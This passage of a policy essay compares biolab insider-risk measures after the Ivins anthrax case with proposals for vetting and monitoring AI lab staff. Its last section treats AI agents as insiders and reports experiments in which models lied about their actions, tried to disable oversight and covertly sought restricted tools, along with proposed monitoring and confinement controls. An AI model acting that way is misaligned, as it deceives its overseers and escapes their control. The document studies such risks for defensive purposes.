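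The panel was not wholly independent of the case it reviewed, because its chair, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted on the FBI's investigation. It also searched for warnings in hindsight, after the FBI had already named Ivins, when almost any odd detail looks significant. One such detail was the question marks he had put beside some questions on a form in 1987. *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a post on the blog emptywheel, agreed that investigators should have noticed them at the time, but found it odd to bring them up so long afterwards.

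We can't tell from one man's history how many scientists with similar records never harm anyone. If, hypothetically, 2% of the 13,609 people with access in 2009 had similar records, a rule against such records would have removed about 270 people to stop one attacker. The rule might also have discouraged others from seeking treatment. The panel offered no formula for spotting attackers. None of its members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

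The failure to follow up is much stronger evidence. Investigators had a psychiatrist's name and signed permission to ask about Ivins, and an interview would have taken almost no effort. They had reason to ask even if he did not later send the letters. The panel concluded that only his involuntary hospitalisation had prevented a mass shooting (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*).

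The Security Risk Assessment, which Congress created after the attacks, would not have made up for this failure, because it does not count treatment that a person sought voluntarily. Ivins's psychiatric history probably would not have disqualified him until he was committed in July 2008, the month he died.

### How AI labs could vet their staff

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would have every employee complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for US security clearances. The lab would check the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the two highest tiers of job sensitivity, it would also interview employees and their references.

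The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest, as well as after a promotion to a higher tier or a warning from its monitoring. In 2009, clearances to work with select agents lasted five years, although the FBI checked some databases in between. More frequent screening makes sense when people become risks after they are hired, but it can still miss them. Linwei Ding's main period of copying at Google lasted about eleven months, so it could have begun and ended between two screenings.

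Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a lighter system for most staff, who would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would need something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

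Fully screening only a small group handles false alarms better than giving everybody a full questionnaire, because the lab can investigate a small group thoroughly. The case for the draft standard's approach would be that a spy can start in a minor job and work upwards, but the standard already requires rescreening on promotion, which covers much of that risk.

A private company can obtain criminal records, but it cannot search the FBI's case files or learn whom a foreign intelligence service has approached. President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, but the memorandum does not require any agency to vet anyone, and it gives companies no new legal powers.

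State law is another obstacle. Many frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy of the firm's report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

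Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the disclosure rules for a few defined roles. Lyons has a point, since a spy who reads the report learns what investigators know, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The 22 people who successfully appealed after being denied access to select agents had each received a specific reason for the denial. If a lab acts on secret recommendations, a rejected employee should at least be able to appeal to an official who can read the file.

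### Nationality and foreign ties

A Chinese citizen working lawfully in the United States can get access to select agents, because the rules exclude only citizens of state sponsors of terrorism. Foreign nationals normally cannot get a full security clearance. AI labs face pressure to move towards this stricter practice.

In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first asked how each company vets and monitors people in privileged roles (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of them can access model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. The senators cited the Chinese Communist Party's record of spying on American companies as their reason for asking.

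Weeks later, the Commerce Department briefly restricted access by nationality. On 12 June it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

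Some evidence suggests that foreign ties matter. The National Research Council cited a Defense Department research centre's analysis of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Among those who began in or after 1990, 58% had relatives or close friends abroad and 35% were naturalised citizens. Divided loyalty was the sole motive of 57%, compared with less than 20% in earlier decades. The recent figures on sole motives rest on about 14 people, since the 7% motivated by money alone was a single person.

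These figures do not support a bar on foreign nationals. Everyone in the study was a US citizen, so such a bar would have stopped none of them. The study also cannot show how often foreign nationals spy, because it excluded them. It does give a reason to ask all employees, including US citizens, about their foreign ties.

American labs would also lose much of their talent if they excluded foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and argues that barring them would push the best towards China, the main alternative. It recommends judging people by their conduct and contacts instead, as American arms-export rules already allow in some cases. Those rules direct employers to look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with agents or nationals of those countries, and business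 ties there.

Some legal limits would remain. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects labs to keep some employees away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but to let them keep access to models in general.

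Foreign contacts are a poor test on their own, because nearly every immigrant has family or friends abroad. A lab that rejected people for having such contacts would exclude much the same group as a ban based on nationality. It could instead use applicants' answers about foreign contacts to decide whom to interview in more depth, and base any refusal on something more specific, such as a concealed contact or an undisclosed payment from a foreign company.

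## Noticing trouble after people have access

A select agent clearance lasted five years, and a scientist's life could change a lot in that time. The FBI received a notice if police arrested and fingerprinted him, but it would not find out that his marriage had ended, that he had started drinking, or that a stranger had offered him money. His coworkers might find out about these things.

The committee therefore strongly emphasized what laboratories do after giving someone access. The press release for its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Securing biological select agents and toxins* (2009), called a culture of trust and responsibility "the most effective way" to prevent deliberate misuse. In the report itself, the committee was slightly more cautious, describing this as one of its most important recommendations.

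### Why the committee expected warning signs

Many of the people accused in major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. The National Research Council committee looked at research on such cases, and on fraud and violence in workplaces and schools. It found that most insiders move gradually from an idea to an action and give signals along the way, even when they have every reason to hide what they intend. Untrained colleagues are likely to miss these signals.

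The committee concluded that active monitoring could catch many of these signs in time, though no system could guarantee it. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) supports the committee's view of when people become dangerous. It reports that most known insiders became threats after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure.

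### From a warning sign to a return to work

In practice, the culture that Recommendation 1 calls for depends on a procedure that exists before anything goes wrong.

Noticing trouble begins with training. Laboratories already had to train everyone before giving them access and again each year, but the content was mostly technical. The committee wanted to add a short module on the warning signs, the expectation that staff report concerns about themselves and each other, and where to report them. It also thought lead scientists needed management training, because they see more of the staff than anyone else but were usually given the position for their research, and many have never learned to supervise people.

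Someone who notices a problem needs a channel they trust for reporting it, such as a hotline or an ombuds office, which hears complaints confidentially. Two experienced ombuds told the committee that people decide whether to come forward based on how their organisation actually behaves, what they think of the local supervisor, and whether the complaint system seems safe and credible. No single policy persuades everybody to come forward. The committee warned that a duty to report, imposed after an incident, could backfire if staff saw it as a punishment.

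The usual response to a report would be help. Many employers pay for an employee assistance programme, a confidential service that offers short-term counselling and refers people to specialists. A manager who notices that someone's work is getting worse can refer that person without diagnosing the problem. An employee might leave the laboratory for a while and come back after treatment, which is standard practice for safety-sensitive jobs in industry. The prospect of returning is important because a scientist who expects a report to end a friend's career will probably keep quiet.

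The airline pilots' union already had something like this, a Professional Standards Committee of trained volunteers who stepped in when other pilots thought stress or a personal conflict meant a colleague should not be flying. The volunteers worked independently of the airline, under strict confidentiality, and kept no written records. They could refer a pilot to an outside mental health expert. Airlines supported the arrangement because it lowered their costs.

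The National Research Council report also lists five traits of effective reporting systems, taken from a review by Sheppard and colleagues (1992):

- **Elegance:** the system is simple, covers many kinds of problem, and lets those who run it give definite answers.
- **Accessibility:** employees know how to make a report and find it easy.
- **Correctness:** investigators can get the information they need and classify it, employees can appeal, and the results make sense to most of them.
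- **Responsiveness:** people who report get a timely reply, and management backs the system with enough authority to make it work.
- **Nonpunitiveness:** nobody suffers for raising a problem, and those who report wrongdoing have their identity protected.

The pilots' committee does very well on the last of these. It is weaker on correctness because it keeps no records, so nobody can connect a report with a similar one from three years earlier. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for getting pilots to talk about stress, but it would be a serious drawback in a laboratory where small thefts or odd requests look suspicious only when considered together, and where managers can face penalties for failing to keep pathogens secure.

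### How far colleagues can be relied on

The committee had not reviewed existing monitoring programmes in detail. It had research on how insiders behave, but no evidence that a programme like the one it proposed had stopped an attack on a laboratory. Because bioterrorism was so rare, the committee suggested studying theft, scientific fraud and complacency in biology instead.

The research on warning signs has the same weakness as the 2011 panel's study of Ivins. It mostly works backwards from people who did something terrible. According to Martin and Mercer, security practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors of who will become an insider threat.

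Warning signs therefore produce false alarms, as screening tests do. But a false alarm in a screening test can lead to someone losing a job, while a mistaken referral to a counsellor may lead only to an awkward conversation. A weak sign can justify offering help even when it doesn't justify removing someone's access. This is a strong argument for Recommendation 1, but only as long as the response stays mild.

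A mild response is harder to maintain when a report concerns a possible crime. A pilot who reports a colleague for drinking may save his life as well as the passengers', but a scientist who reports a colleague for taking a vial home may send him to prison. The National Research Council committee asked whether trust built for safety would extend to security, but did not answer. It also left open what should happen to people who report themselves, and whether fear of a lawsuit would stop managers from acting.

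The committee wanted laboratories to handle most problems locally, and to get to know the police and the FBI before they needed them. A 2008 survey by the Federation of American Scientists and the FBI found that scientists viewed the FBI less favourably than the general public did, although only about 13% of those asked replied. The committee also noted that confidentiality rules might prevent a counsellor from passing on a warning unless the laboratory had agreed a protocol beforehand. Staff would also need to know the protocol, to understand what a counsellor could keep private.

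### Suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents

The 2012 rule required laboratories with Tier 1 agents to adopt parts of this system. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) explains how to comply. Its references include the 2009 report and the press conference at which prosecutors accused Ivins.

Before granting access, the institution assesses the "whole person". It can check employment, education, criminal records and references, and interview the applicant. Unlike the FBI's Security Risk Assessment, this assessment requires judgement. Several arrests without a conviction may count against an applicant, while the time since an offence, good work afterwards and honesty about the offence may count in the applicant's favour.

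Once people have access, the regulations require three things: a way to report oneself and colleagues, training in how the system works, and continued monitoring. Institutions choose the methods. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance and health evaluations, and periodic reviews of criminal records and of whether each person still needs access. It also suggests limiting some staff to working hours. Its examples of what to report include:

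- a marked decline in someone's work, or growing withdrawal, anger or unexplained absence
- threats, or signs of alcohol or drug abuse
- laboratory work that does not match an official project
- requests for security information without a reason
- unauthorised work outside normal hours.

The last three are more useful than the first two because they concern what someone does with the agents or the building. Many people go through an angry or withdrawn period, but far fewer have an innocent reason to run experiments that aren't part of any project. But Ivins's hours alone at night might not have fit the last description, since a trusted scientist may have permission to work late.

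The guidance also encourages institutions to let people give up their access temporarily, for example during a long illness, without anyone having to tell the government. This is close to what the committee wanted. But anonymous reporting, a ban on reprisals and a right of appeal are only recommended or optional, so an institution could comply with the law without the features that make people willing to report. The rules also do not specifically require institutions to monitor medication or medical problems, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, although staff with Tier 1 access must belong to an occupational health programme.

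There is little evidence on whether these measures work. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, report that there is no mechanism for evaluating whether the select agent rules reduce the risk of misuse. They also argue that the extra requirements may lead laboratories to study other organisms, which would leave fewer experts to respond to an outbreak.

The government was slower to adopt the protective side of the aviation model. In 2014 CDC staff used an untested procedure to kill anthrax bacteria, then moved samples that were still live to a less secure laboratory. Seventy-five employees were exposed, though none became ill. After this and two other incidents, federal advisers proposed an anonymous, voluntary and non-punitive system for reporting accidents and near misses. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) found that nobody had created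 it by 2022. The government had not addressed six of the advisers' 33 recommended actions and had only partly addressed another 11. Laboratories must report accidents, and they reported 193 releases in 2018, but compulsory reports to a regulator are a poor way to learn about near misses.

### Monitoring staff at AI labs

AI labs can observe much of their employees' work because it happens on company computers. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, proposes periodic criminal checks and account audits for the two lowest SenL tiers. For the highest tier, it proposes intensive monitoring of how people use the most restricted systems. Specialists in information security, personnel, law and physical security would share information, and the lab could suspend someone's access when signs of risk appeared.

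This kind of monitoring would suit a case like Linwei Ding's. Watching for copied confidential files should produce fewer false alarms than watching for bad moods, because copying is much closer to the offence. Monitoring would be less effective against an employee who memorises a training method, and a lab would still depend on colleagues to notice him asking about projects he does not work on.

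The SL5 draft pays much less attention to what happens to the employee than the 2009 committee did. It provides for suspending access but does not mention counselling or a route back to work. When a foreign intelligence service approaches an engineer who is in debt, he has a reason to hide it from the lab if he expects to lose his job. The draft's duty to report foreign contacts will work much better if an honest report is usually safe for the employee.

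Privacy law may limit the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether it is feasible in California and Illinois. California gives employees rights over the personal data that companies hold about them, and Illinois restricts the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints.

Labs publish little about how they watch for insiders. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI isolated some of its technology from outside networks, controlled entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans, and blocked unapproved internet connections. It also used "information tenting", which allowed staff to discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues admitted to it. Even so, the best current practice at frontier labs falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), according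 to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Most of the new security measures reported at OpenAI restrict access and do little to reveal a change in an employee. Tenting may make such a change harder to see. Fewer people know what a colleague is supposed to be working on, so fewer can tell when he is doing something else.

### Secrecy and employees who raise safety concerns

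Secrecy also makes it harder for employees to warn anyone that the lab itself is doing something dangerous. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) explains that US government definitions of insider risk include unauthorised disclosure even by people who believe they are doing right. A monitoring system may have difficulty distinguishing an engineer who gathers documents for a regulator from one who gathers them for a competitor.

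California has protected some of these employees since January 2026, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish certain disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

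These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists.

The anonymous channel closely resembles what the 2009 committee recommended, and the monthly update provides some of the responsiveness on the committee's list. But a lab that records everything its staff do on company computers could easily work out who sent an anonymous report. To protect anonymity, it would have to keep the channel outside its monitoring, perhaps by paying an independent firm to run it. This would also help security, because an employee with a credible way to raise a concern inside the company has less reason to take documents out of it.

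### AI agents with the access of employees

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly have access that companies used to give only to staff. Martin and Mercer argue that such a system can be an insider in the same sense as a person. It may be untrustworthy from the start or become so later. New data might change its behaviour, developers might gradually alter its instructions, or an attacker might secretly add some.

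They think several ideas from personnel security carry over. An organisation should evaluate a system before trusting it, give it no more access than it needs, and watch for access that accumulates over time. It should also look for unusual behaviour and repeat its checks when the system is updated. They suggest having models from different vendors check each other's output, the role attentive colleagues play in personnel security.

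Personal warning signs are of little use for AI agents, which have no marriages or debts. Martin and Mercer consider it even harder to know what to look for in a model than in a person. However, an organisation can test a model thousands of times, which no employee would tolerate.

Testing has limits too. In experiments, models have lied about their actions, tried to disable oversight and covertly sought access to restricted tools, according to Pistillo and colleagues of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. They acknowledge that a model may not behave this way in ordinary use, but note that occasional anomalies have occurred outside experiments. They recommend adversarial testing in realistic conditions, continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both the testing and the monitoring.

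This advice is meant for government agencies and contractors, but AI labs have at least as much reason to follow it, because their AI agents may work on the lab's own models. The SL5 draft already includes one such control, under which experiments that a model designs and runs would take place in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. The 2009 committee hoped that counselling and the promise of a return to work would persuade people to come forward, but neither has an obvious equivalent for a model. A lab can also suspend one scientist while the others carry on, whereas thousands of agents may be copies of one model, and a flaw in one copy is probably present in all. Withdrawing the model could stop much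 of the lab's work, so managers would be under pressure to find reasons to dismiss a warning. This makes it especially important to follow the memo's advice to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access.
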